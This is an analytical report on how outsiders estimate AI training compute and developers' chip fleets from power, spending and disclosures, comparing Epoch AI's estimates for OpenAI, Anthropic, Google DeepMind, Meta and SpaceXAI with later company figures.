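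Evidence about the particular training run is much better. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, basing the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric means are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation of the chips' 16-bit peak, the run used 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Combining the ranges for chips and days in logarithms gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.7 in either direction, before any error in the utilisation.

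At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the central cost estimate is about $390 million, or 8% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Someone who knew only the $5 billion total would have had no good reason to choose a share of 8% over 3% or 30%.

### The EU's formula for a single model

A developer that has to check its own model against the European threshold can use the same kind of calculation with much better data. The European Commission (2025) sets it out in guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models:

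C = N × L × H × U

The training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of each chip in FLOP per second and U the average utilisation. If the provider uses several types of chip, H is their average peak rate, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

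One of the Commission's examples is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak rate of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 10^23 FLOP.

The provider therefore needs records of which chips worked on the model, when, and how efficiently. It doesn't need a training share, because N and L already refer to one model. Outsiders can look up H once they know the chip type and number format. They can sometimes estimate N and L for a famous run, as with GPT-4.5, but they usually have to assume U.

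The guidelines also allow providers to count operations from the model's design. For many large language models, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total Meta reported. This method needs no information about chips or utilisation. It works well for outsiders when a developer publishes both numbers, but the developers of the leading closed models generally don't.

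Providers must also decide which operations to count toward a model's total. The European Commission includes the computing used to generate private synthetic data, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The provider can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, calculations repeated to save memory, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the new one learns. The legal total therefore excludes much of the computing that company accounts record as research and development spending.

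All operations count equally, whatever their number format. A provider that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and gets more operations from the same chips moves closer to the threshold, even if its electricity use and spending stay the same.

The Commission accepts a compute estimate if the provider believes the actual figure is within 30% of it, and expects the provider to document its assumptions. A provider that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used slightly more than the 10^25 threshold while staying within the margin. If an outsider made the same estimate with an error factor of 1.8, the model could have used anywhere from 4.4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

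## Estimating one developer's compute from several indicators

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment but $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. By the end of June it had also signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Other companies therefore own almost all the computing capacity Anthropic uses, so a list of chip owners is of little use for estimating how much it has.

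### Who owns the chips and who uses them

OpenAI also rents its chips, a policy its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes as "partnering rather than owning". In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) adds that OpenAI relied on a single provider three years earlier and now uses several, so its chips are spread across fleets that also serve other customers.

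Google and Meta pose the opposite problem. They own very large fleets of chips, but their AI labs share them with search, advertising and social media and, at Google, with cloud customers such as Anthropic.

SpaceX's compute was simple to estimate until May 2026, because its AI laboratory used everything in its Colossus data centers. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, and Google agreed to rent 110,000 SpaceX chips starting in October. By mid-2026 the two sites held about 1.4 million H100e, of which Epoch AI thinks about 1.1 million remained for SpaceX's own laboratory. Adding the chips Anthropic rents to the chips SpaceX owns would count the rented chips twice.

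Some compute is hard to attribute to a single company. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves this compute out of OpenAI's total, but thinks it could equal up to about 25% of OpenAI's fleet. Including it would raise the estimate for the end of 2025 from 1.74 million H100e to as much as 2.2 million.

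### OpenAI's compute from its power

The September 2026 estimate for OpenAI starts with the power figures that Friar published and adjusts them in steps.

| Step | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported power, end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | Fixed |
| Rounding in the reported figure | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Whether the figure includes cooling | × 0.99 | × 0.73 to 1.05 |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's own total | × 1.04 | × 0.90 to 1.20 |
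| IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441–2,291 MW |
| Allowance for equipment outside the servers | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 |
| Deployment lag, which affects the chip mix | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters |
| Installed capacity | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million |

The same method gives 384,000 H100e for the end of 2024, with an interval from 276,000 to 485,000. OpenAI therefore added about 1.36 million H100e in 2025, while its reported power rose by 1,300 MW. This is roughly 1,040 H100e per added megawatt, which is between the H100's 688 and the GB200's 1,211 and implies that Blackwell chips took about two-thirds of the new power.

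The interval for 2025 extends further down than up, mostly because of the 10% chance that OpenAI's figure included cooling. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely partly because it would put OpenAI at just over 1 million H100e, which seems surprisingly low. This is reasonable, but it means choosing an input based partly on an expectation about the answer. If that expectation came partly from OpenAI's spending, the power estimate is not fully independent of the spending estimate.

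### OpenAI's compute from its spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The estimator first has to convert these yearly totals into rates of spending at each year's end. If spending grew by a steady factor G each year,

year-end rate = year's total × G × ln G / (G − 1)

Here G is 2.4 and the multiplier is 1.5, so OpenAI was spending at a rate of about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.5 billion at the end of 2025.

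Epoch AI converts such rates at rental prices and gets 506,000 H100e (interval 297,000 to 773,000) for the end of 2024 and 1.64 million (interval 1.14 million to 2.41 million) for the end of 2025. Assuming steady growth, these results imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour. Dividing the 2025 total by $1.70 without the first step would give 1.1 million H100e, which is the average for the year.

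The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 6%. Some of that agreement is luck, because if their errors were independent and as large as the published intervals suggest, the estimates would be this close only about one time in six. The estimates of how much OpenAI's capacity grew in 2025 differ much more, at 4.5-fold based on power and 3.2-fold based on spending.

Epoch AI prefers the power route because OpenAI stated its power directly, whereas the spending route needs assumptions about prices and about how spending rose within each year. Epoch AI also found a weaker clue in Nvidia's annual report, which mentions that cloud purchases by an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a "meaningful amount" of revenue. The power estimate equals about 13% of all the capacity Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share fits Nvidia's description, but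 a share half or twice as large would fit too.

Revenue is another possible indicator. Friar writes that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", and the published figures come to about $10 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The ratio doesn't carry over to other companies. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, which would imply about 0.9 gigawatts, well below the 1.4 gigawatts that OpenAI attributed to it. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the next three months, but nobody suggests that its data center capacity also tripled.

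### What happens if the factors stay fixed

An analyst at the end of 2025 might have known the new power and spending figures but still used the conversion factors from a year earlier.

| Estimate of OpenAI's capacity | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 H100e | 506,000 H100e |
| End of 2025, updated factors | 1.74 million | 1.64 million |
| End of 2025, factors from 2024 | 1.22 million | 1.21 million |

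The 2024 power factor of about 640 H100e per megawatt gives an estimate 30% below the updated one and outside its 90% interval. Holding the price at $2.30 per H100e-hour gives almost the same result, so an analyst who used both values would have seen the two indicators agree to within 1% even though both were far too low.

The close agreement is partly a coincidence, because the estimate based on spending started higher and grew more slowly. The errors ran in the direction they did because compute per megawatt and compute per dollar both rose in 2025.

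### Combining the two estimates

For the end of 2024, when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.3, it is tempting to combine them. The standard method gives each estimate a weight inversely proportional to its variance, the square of its typical error. Because the errors are multiplicative, the calculation uses logarithms:

weight on power = (1 / s₁²) / (1 / s₁² + 1 / s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the logs of the power and spending estimates. A 90% interval covers 3.29 standard deviations. The log of 485,000 / 276,000 is 0.56, so s₁ is 0.17. The log of 773,000 / 297,000 is 0.96, so s₂ is 0.29. Power gets a weight of 74% and spending 26%, and the weighted average of the logs corresponds to about 412,000 H100e.

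If the errors are independent, the 90% interval runs from 323,000 to 526,000, which is proportionally narrower than either original interval. The table shows what happens if the errors are correlated. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always move together. Each row uses the best weights for its correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on power | Combined estimate | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
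|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 412,000 | 323,000–526,000 | 1.63 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 403,000 | 307,000–527,000 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 391,000 | 296,000–518,000 | 1.75 |
| Power estimate alone | 100% | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 1.76 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the spending estimate adds almost no information, and at 0.59 its best weight falls to zero. An analyst who assumed independence would report the narrow interval in the top row.

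Nobody has measured the correlation, but there are good reasons to think it is positive. Both estimates leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, and both rest on figures that probably came from OpenAI. The same analysts chose the ranges for both and could see when the results disagreed. However, a wrong guess about the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips would add little shared error. It would change the power estimate but hardly affect the spending estimate, because the H100 and GB200 rented for the same price per H100e in 2025. The correlation is therefore probably well below 1, but even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of combining the estimates.

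### The other four developers

The other estimates for the end of 2025 rest on thinner evidence, except for SpaceX's.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.75 | What the reported gigawatts include |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | DeepMind's share of Google's fleet |
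| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | The laboratory's share of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 | When part of Colossus 2 opened |

Anthropic had not published a figure for its power, so Epoch AI used one from an OpenAI memo to investors, 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small, and the model uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Uncertainty about power accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the final estimate, and uncertainty about compute per megawatt accounts for the rest.

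Anthropic's spending implies a lower figure. Its reported $6.8 billion for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, whereas its power in the memo was 74% of OpenAI's. If its spending grew steadily, Anthropic was spending $10.8 billion a year by December 2025, enough to rent about 720,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour. At that rate of spending, it could have rented 1.19 million only if it paid about $1.03 an hour. It may have paid that little, because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. Its spending may also have risen sharply late in the year, which would put the December rate above $10.8 billion. Epoch AI suggests both explanations and also considers a difference in accounting.

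Data centers provide a partial check. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and a Mississippi site that Anthropic probably uses had about 200,000. Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so its total could plausibly exceed 1 million H100e, but data from the known sites isn't enough to estimate by how much.

Another check is too loose to be much use. If Trainium2 chips used half of Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic had about 58% of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had deployed, which Epoch AI considers plausible. Until March 2026, however, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed about 2.5 million. That estimate would have made Anthropic's share 32%, which would also have seemed plausible.

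Another problem with the estimate of Anthropic's growth is that it mixes two methods. The end-2024 figure of 209,000 H100e comes from spending and the end-2025 figure from power, so the apparent 5.7-fold growth includes any constant difference between the methods. For OpenAI, mixing the methods this way would lower the estimated growth in 2025 from 4.5-fold to 3.4-fold.

#### Guessing a share of a fleet

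For Google DeepMind, the calculation begins with the 3.4 million H100e that Google had running, about half of which, by Google's account, served its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind used 57% of the rest:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. The two percentages are largely guesses, with ranges of 20% to 61% and 40% to 81%. Even the 50% is less firm than it sounds, because Google didn't specify whether it was dividing power, money or computing capacity.

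Other evidence on the split is hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40% of all Google's compute. With half going to cloud, that leaves only 10% for the Gemini chatbot, AI answers in search, advertising and everything else Google does with AI. Alphabet's accounts also include $16.8 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research. If half of that paid for compute at $1 per H100e-hour, both of which are guesses, it would support almost 1 million H100e for research alone.

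How Meta divides its compute is equally unclear. It owned about 2.3 million H100e, of which roughly 1.7 million were running, and Epoch AI attributes 33% to 80% of those to the laboratory, plus a small amount of rented compute. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", but this only loosely limits the laboratory's share. For example, if 30% of the spending had nothing to do with AI, and the core business, including that 30%, took 51%, the recommendation systems would have received 21% of the total and the laboratory 49%, which would be 70% of the AI spending.

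Knowing exactly how many chips Google and Meta own would hardly narrow the estimates for their AI labs, because each lab's share is also uncertain. Even if Google's running fleet were known exactly, the upper estimate for DeepMind would still be 2.1 times the lower one. For Meta's lab, the ratio would be about 2.5.

Estimates can be much better when the sites are well documented and only one company uses them, as with Colossus. According to company statements, Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had another 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e, by October 2025. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented compute to the combined 554,000. The main uncertainty is whether some of a further 110,000 chips were running by 31 December; the model's estimated probability is one in three. If all of them were running, the total would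 be about 890,000 H100e, but satellite evidence suggests that the second phase had not opened by January 2026.

This precision depends on SpaceX's laboratory being the only user, which stopped being true with the rental agreements of 2026. Future estimates for SpaceXAI will also have to include its share of the compute, though a published contract is a much better basis for that share than a guess.

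#### Comparing developers

Shared errors make a combined estimate less accurate but can improve a comparison. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the 1.4 gigawatts in its memo about Anthropic probably did too. Subtracting cooling from both figures would lower both estimates but leave their ratio about the same.

If the errors in the published estimates are independent, there is about a 92% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 97%. Epoch AI says that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind", partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money that year. The order of the top two is much less certain, since the same calculation gives only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead of Google DeepMind.

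### What fisheries scientists learned from conflicting indices

Fisheries scientists often have several indices of the same stock, which often disagree. For Spanish mackerel off the US Atlantic coast, they had seven, from different kinds of fishing gear and records. The correlations between pairs ranged from −0.64 to 0.44, so some indices rose while others fell, and the scientists who assessed the stock could not justify preferring any one.

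*Hierarchical analysis of multiple noisy abundance indices* (Conn, 2010) combines several indices of fish abundance by modeling each one as the same underlying trend, multiplied by a constant and distorted by two kinds of error. The first is sampling error, which scientists had already estimated. The second comes from everything else that shifts an index, such as changes in where the fish go. The model estimates this second error from how far each index departs from the common trend, and gives less weight to indices that depart further.

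In 1,000 simulations with 4 to 10 indices and independent errors, combining the indices reduced the average squared error from 0.071 for a single index to 0.011, about what one would expect from averaging roughly seven independent measurements. A plain average was just as accurate when the indices were equally noisy, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92% of the time, and only 86% when the indices differed a lot in quality. A plain average can therefore understate the uncertainty even when the errors are independent.

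For n equally good estimates whose errors all have correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the average is

s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) / n

Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error. If the estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging four reduces the typical error by only 21%, and adding more estimates can't reduce it by more than 29%.

The mackerel model also can't detect an error that all the indices share, because it estimates errors only from disagreement between indices. Conn warns that it doesn't control for long-term trends in catchability. The scientists had already adjusted the mackerel indices for an assumed steady improvement in fishing technology. If they had assumed the wrong rate, all the indices would have been wrong together and the model would not have detected it. The same test would miss a shared error in the estimates from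 OpenAI's power and spending, which nearly agree at 1.22 million and 1.21 million H100e when converted with factors from 2024.

If most indices are bad, a model can discount a good one. Conn imagines a marine reserve where fish are recovering while stocks outside it decline. If most of the indices come from outside, the model may treat the one from inside as unusually noisy and give it little weight. An analyst with three estimates based on old conversion factors and one chip count could likewise give the chip count too little weight.

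Averaging is also a poor response when one source may be measuring something else. Conn cites Schnute and Hilborn, who warn that a compromise between contradictory sources can mislead and propose giving each source some probability of being uninformative. Epoch AI does something similar when it assigns a 10% chance that OpenAI's gigawatts included cooling. The same method would suit Anthropic, where the estimate is 1.19 million H100e from power and 720,000 from spending at OpenAI's price. Averaging the two gives about 950,000, which fits neither explanation of the gap well. If Anthropic's chips were cheaper, the higher figure is about right, and if the memo exaggerated its power, the lower one may be.

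### Changes since September 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page was updated in late November 2026, but its latest estimates of developers' compute are still dated 9 September. The only discrepancy is in the figure for SpaceXAI, which is 615,000 H100e (interval 551,000 to 700,000) in the launch announcement and 635,000 in the current methodology. The September changelog lists only the initial release and doesn't explain the difference, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the other developers.

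Newer evidence on spending shows that the rental prices used to convert dollars into compute are now rising, after falling earlier. In May, Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026 as developers competed for chips. Google's agreement with SpaceX works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour if the chips are GB200s. A year earlier, a three-year rental of the same chip cost $1.30 per H100e-hour.

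Contract length could make a large difference when estimating Anthropic's compute from its spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's amended IPO filing, which shows that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure spending. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

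Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic spent $5 billion at $1.50 per H100e-hour and $5 billion at $4.50. Over the 2,208 hours of the quarter, that would pay for an average of 1.5 million H100e at the lower price and 0.5 million at the higher one, or 2.0 million in total. An analyst who applied $1.50 to the whole $10 billion would estimate 3.0 million.

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. With steady growth, it would be spending at a rate of $83 billion a year by December. At the 2025 price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, OpenAI could rent 5.6 million H100e for that amount, but at a price 30% higher it could rent only 4.3 million. The average price it pays is probably between the two, because it mostly rents under long contracts signed at older prices. An estimator who expected prices to keep falling, as they had since 2023, would get more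 than 5.6 million.

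## How estimates have compared with later disclosures

Companies occasionally publish a number that outsiders have tried to estimate. The table compares these numbers with estimates by Epoch AI and with two estimates reconstructed from other analysts' forecasts and press reports. A ratio above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Quantity | Estimate | Direct figure | Ratio | Estimate made before the disclosure? |
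|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 chips, first estimate | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 | Yes |
| Trainium2 chips, later model | 1.9 million | 1.4 million | 1.4 | No |
| Trainium2 chips, from a production forecast | 1.38 million | 1.4 million | 0.98 | Partly |
| Nvidia Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | 1.08 | No |
| Nvidia Hopper revenue | $126 billion | $100 billion | 1.26 | No |
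| Nvidia Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | 0.85 | No |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 chips, 2025 | 81,000–108,000 | 110,000 | 0.73–0.98 | No |
| Cooling capacity of a Google building in Omaha | 210.5 MW | 211.7 MW | 0.99 | Not stated |
| Other sites in Epoch AI's database | Various | Various | 0.77–1.18 | No |

### Amazon's Trainium2

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon (2026) reported "1.4 million chips landed" in its quarterly results.

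Amazon doesn't report revenue from Trainium2 alone, so Epoch AI couldn't divide revenue by price. It started instead from two campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison County, Mississippi, which Amazon built mainly or entirely for Anthropic:

total = chips at the two campuses / (campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2)

Epoch AI later published a version of this model to show what the campus evidence implies without Amazon's total.

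| Input | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle | 714,000 | 500,000–1 million |
| Chips in Madison County | 320,000 | 190,000–540,000 |
| Campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 | Not given | 70%–85% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 | Not given | 60%–90% |

The formula gives about 1.8 million chips at the midpoints of the two shares. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that interval.

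Given these campus figures, a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips is possible only if both shares are at the bottom of their ranges, which would put 42% of the chips (70% of 60%) at the campuses. A total of 1.4 million would put 74% there, close to the maximum of 77%.

The campus figures may also be too high. Amazon's February announcement put Project Rainier, a name it often uses for New Carlisle alone, at "500,000+" chips. If New Carlisle had only 500,000, the two campuses held 59% of the 1.4 million, near the middle of the assumed range. Amazon also says that Claude runs on more than one million Trainium2 chips. If the total was still 1.4 million then, Anthropic's share was at least 71%, which fits the assumed 60% to 90%. So Amazon's total shows that the first estimate was wrong, but not which assumption caused the error.

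Relying on company plans would also have led to an overestimate. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reported 500,000 chips at Project Rainier and a plan for 1 million by the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expected just under a million at the largest campus. Assuming that Amazon had met its plan would have given an estimate of 1.32 million chips at the two campuses and, at the same midpoint shares, about 2.3 million in total.

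Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and the figure probably describes early February rather than 31 December. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities could add an error of about 10%, far too little to explain the gap.

A much older forecast came closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley expected the chip manufacturer TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. A SemiAnalysis chart implies that production in 2025 was about four times that in 2024, so adding a quarter of Morgan Stanley's number for 2024 gives a total of 1.38 million. Some of this accuracy is probably luck, because the forecast counted chips at a late stage of manufacture, before delivery. An accurate forecast is also easy to find once the answer is known. There is no disclosure for Amazon's older chips, and analysts' figures for 2024 imply anything from 200,000 to 1 million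 of them.

Epoch AI replaced its own estimate with Amazon's figure in March 2026. The correction removed 1.1 million chips, or about 720,000 H100 equivalents, which is less than 4% of the world's total. A global estimate can therefore be fairly accurate even when the estimate for one supplier is badly wrong.

### Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips

Epoch AI used Nvidia's revenue to estimate 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding versions made for China. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips, which is only 2% below Huang's. The gap is wider in computing capacity, at about 10.7 million H100 equivalents compared with Huang's 11.6 million, because each Blackwell has more capacity than a Hopper.

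Epoch AI may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, but this would explain only part of the error. The 300,000 extra Hoppers in its estimate account for about $8 billion, enough to buy roughly 200,000 Blackwells, but its Blackwell estimate was 460,000 too low. Epoch AI suggests that its Blackwell prices may also have been too high, or that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than Epoch AI assumed.

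Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs because it counted the two dies in each chip separately. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reported the figure as 6 million units over four quarters, while CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* reported it as 6 million GPUs "so far this year". Anyone who took these reports literally would have thought Epoch AI had missed more than half of the chips.

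Huang's numbers are also round, and he got another one wrong in the same speech. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin*, Nvidia's finance team later lowered his revenue forecast. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, his 4 million Hoppers could be anywhere from 3.5 million to 4.5 million, which includes Epoch AI's estimate. But his 6 million dies would be 5.5 million to 6.5 million, or 2.75 million to 3.25 million Blackwells, so rounding doesn't explain the Blackwell gap.

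Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Hopper chips differs from Nvidia's count by 8%, but Epoch AI set its chip prices partly to match that count. Those prices were higher than the $25,000 per chip that Huang's figures imply. At $25,000, the revenue that Epoch AI attributes to Hopper would correspond to 5 million chips, 26% more than Huang reported. The 8% error is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would predict an unknown number.

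The Blackwell comparison is a better test because Epoch AI left that gap unresolved, although here too Epoch AI knew the answer in advance. In Epoch AI's 90% interval for Blackwell sales in a single quarter, the upper bound is about 1.37 times the lower bound. An interval of the same relative width around 2.54 million would run from 2.2 million to just under 3.0 million, which would put Huang's figure at its upper edge.

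### Power and cooling at individual sites

Epoch AI has found two documented cooling capacities to compare with its model's estimates, including one for Google's building in Omaha, and describes the estimates as "near-perfect" in both cases. The Omaha permit lists the cooling towers' nominal capacity, so that comparison tests how well the model estimates cooling capacity from fan size, but not how well it estimates the power the computers draw.

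At other sites, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Some of these reference values are themselves estimates, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The largest error was greater before Epoch AI tuned the model using the reference data. The range therefore shows how well the model fits the sites used for tuning, and errors at new sites are likely to be larger.

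All of these results are within a factor of 1.4 of the reference value. Epoch AI expects only 80% of its IT power estimates to be that close, so if that figure held for these sites, about one in five results should have fallen outside the range. The stated uncertainty may be too wide, or the tuning may have made the errors at these sites unusually small. More sites with documented power would help to settle this.

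Power estimates can vary considerably even for one well-documented site. Epoch AI compared six estimates for Stargate Abilene and chose 147 MW per building. The highest of the six, 190 MW, is 29% above that figure. Because Epoch AI considered all six, none of them is an independent check on its result.

The range of 77% to 118% presumably describes sites where Epoch AI had identified the cooling equipment correctly. Its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1.5 gigawatts, relied on a misidentification. The range therefore leaves out this risk, which is hard to estimate from one known case.

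Construction spending could be an even worse guide to power. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a draft in which SpaceX put the cost of the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure from a later version of the filing. Epoch AI's cost model allows $12 million per megawatt of IT power for buildings, land and utilities. If both figures cover the same costs, an analyst who applied the model to SpaceX's construction spending would have underestimated the site's power by a factor of 4.4. The $2.7 million is far too low to include the chips, but it is unclear what else it leaves out.

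### Securities filings and training runs

Cambricon's 2025 annual report makes it possible to test the revenue method with prices reported in the press. Reports in September 2025 put the market price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the year's 6.48 billion yuan of revenue by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, which is 2% to 27% below the count derived from the annual report.

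The match for 2024 looks better but is weaker evidence. Analysts had estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 of its 590 chips. Judging by its annual report, Cambricon produced about 25,000 chips of all kinds that year and sold about 39,000, but the report doesn't list 590s separately. Epoch AI settled on 25,000 partly because of the analysts' estimates, so the agreement can't confirm them.

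An earlier press report of Anthropic's spending can be checked against the company's IPO filing. The report put 2025 spending at $6.8 billion, a figure Epoch AI used in its September 2026 estimates. The filing gives $2.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and, as Downing reported, $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. If spending grew at a constant rate, the second half of 2025 would be the geometric mean of the two, about $4.6 billion, and the year's total would be $6.9 billion. This supports the press figure, though the two may not cover exactly the same costs. The comparison doesn't test the conversion from dollars to chips, which is much less certain.

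Outside estimates of a single training run that the developer later confirmed or corrected are hard to find. Developers who publish the number of training operations, as Meta did for Llama 3 405B, tend to do so in their own technical reports, while developers of the leading closed models generally publish nothing that an estimate could be checked against.

A fully disclosed training run can be used to test how accurate an outsider's estimate might have been. Meta reported 30.8 million H100-hours for Llama 3 405B. An outsider who knew only that figure and assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% of the 16-bit peak would have estimated 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's reported total, 3.8 × 10^25, is at the top of that range, and the geometric midpoint would have been a third too low. A real outsider would also have had to estimate the chip-hours.

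### How independent the comparisons are

Of Epoch AI's chip estimates in the table, only the first for Trainium2 was clearly on record before Amazon published its number, and it has the largest error. One case isn't enough to conclude that estimates made without a disclosure are usually off by a factor of 1.8. Trainium2 was also harder to estimate than Nvidia's chips because Epoch AI had no revenue figure to start from. The smaller errors for Nvidia don't establish that the method is accurate to within 15%, though, because the analysts already knew Huang's totals.

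A disclosure usually improves an estimate more than anything else estimators could find, so they use it as an input as soon as it appears. Epoch AI did this with the research spending reported in MiniMax's and Z.ai's listing documents. Estimators can't then test the new estimate against that disclosure, although they can still use it to test forecasts recorded earlier.

The companies that disclose figures are also not a random sample. Huawei and Google, for example, publish no totals for their AI chips. Epoch AI revised its estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, which was more than either of its errors for Nvidia's chip counts, but no disclosure shows whether the new estimate is more accurate.

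All of these tests involve companies with no known motive to hide their totals from the estimator. Amazon published its chip count among the highlights of its financial results, and Huang gave his figures in a speech promoting Nvidia's sales. If anything, both had reason to give large numbers. The errors in the table come from mistakes about prices, customers and equipment, so a treaty verifier can't use them to estimate how much larger the errors would be if a company were trying to mislead.

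### What a fair test would require

In a fair test, the estimator records a central estimate and an interval before the company discloses the true figure. The estimator also has to define the quantity exactly, including the date and whether it covers chips delivered or chips running. Otherwise, the estimator can later choose whichever definition best fits the disclosed figure.

The size of the error is easiest to compare as a logarithm:

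error = ln(estimate / disclosed value)

The error is 0.58 for the first Trainium2 estimate and −0.17 for Blackwell. The average error over many cases shows whether estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the average absolute error shows how far off they typically are.

The intervals need a separate check. About 90% of 90% intervals should contain the disclosed value, but an estimator could achieve that by making every interval enormous. Statisticians therefore use a score that penalizes both width and misses. For a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, it is

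score = ln(top / bottom) + 20 × (log distance by which the interval misses)

and lower is better. If Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate had come with an interval of the same relative width as the later model's, it would have run from about 1.7 million to 3.6 million. It would have missed Amazon's figure and scored 5.0. An interval of a factor of two in either direction, from 1.25 million to 5 million, would have included the figure and scored 1.4.

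A handful of cases can't show whether an estimator's intervals are reliable. If an estimator's 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time, there is still about a 24% chance that the first four will all contain it, compared with 66% for an estimator whose intervals are accurate. The difference is much clearer with 20 independent cases, where the accurate estimator has about an 87% chance that at least 17 intervals will contain the true value and the overconfident one has only an 11% chance.

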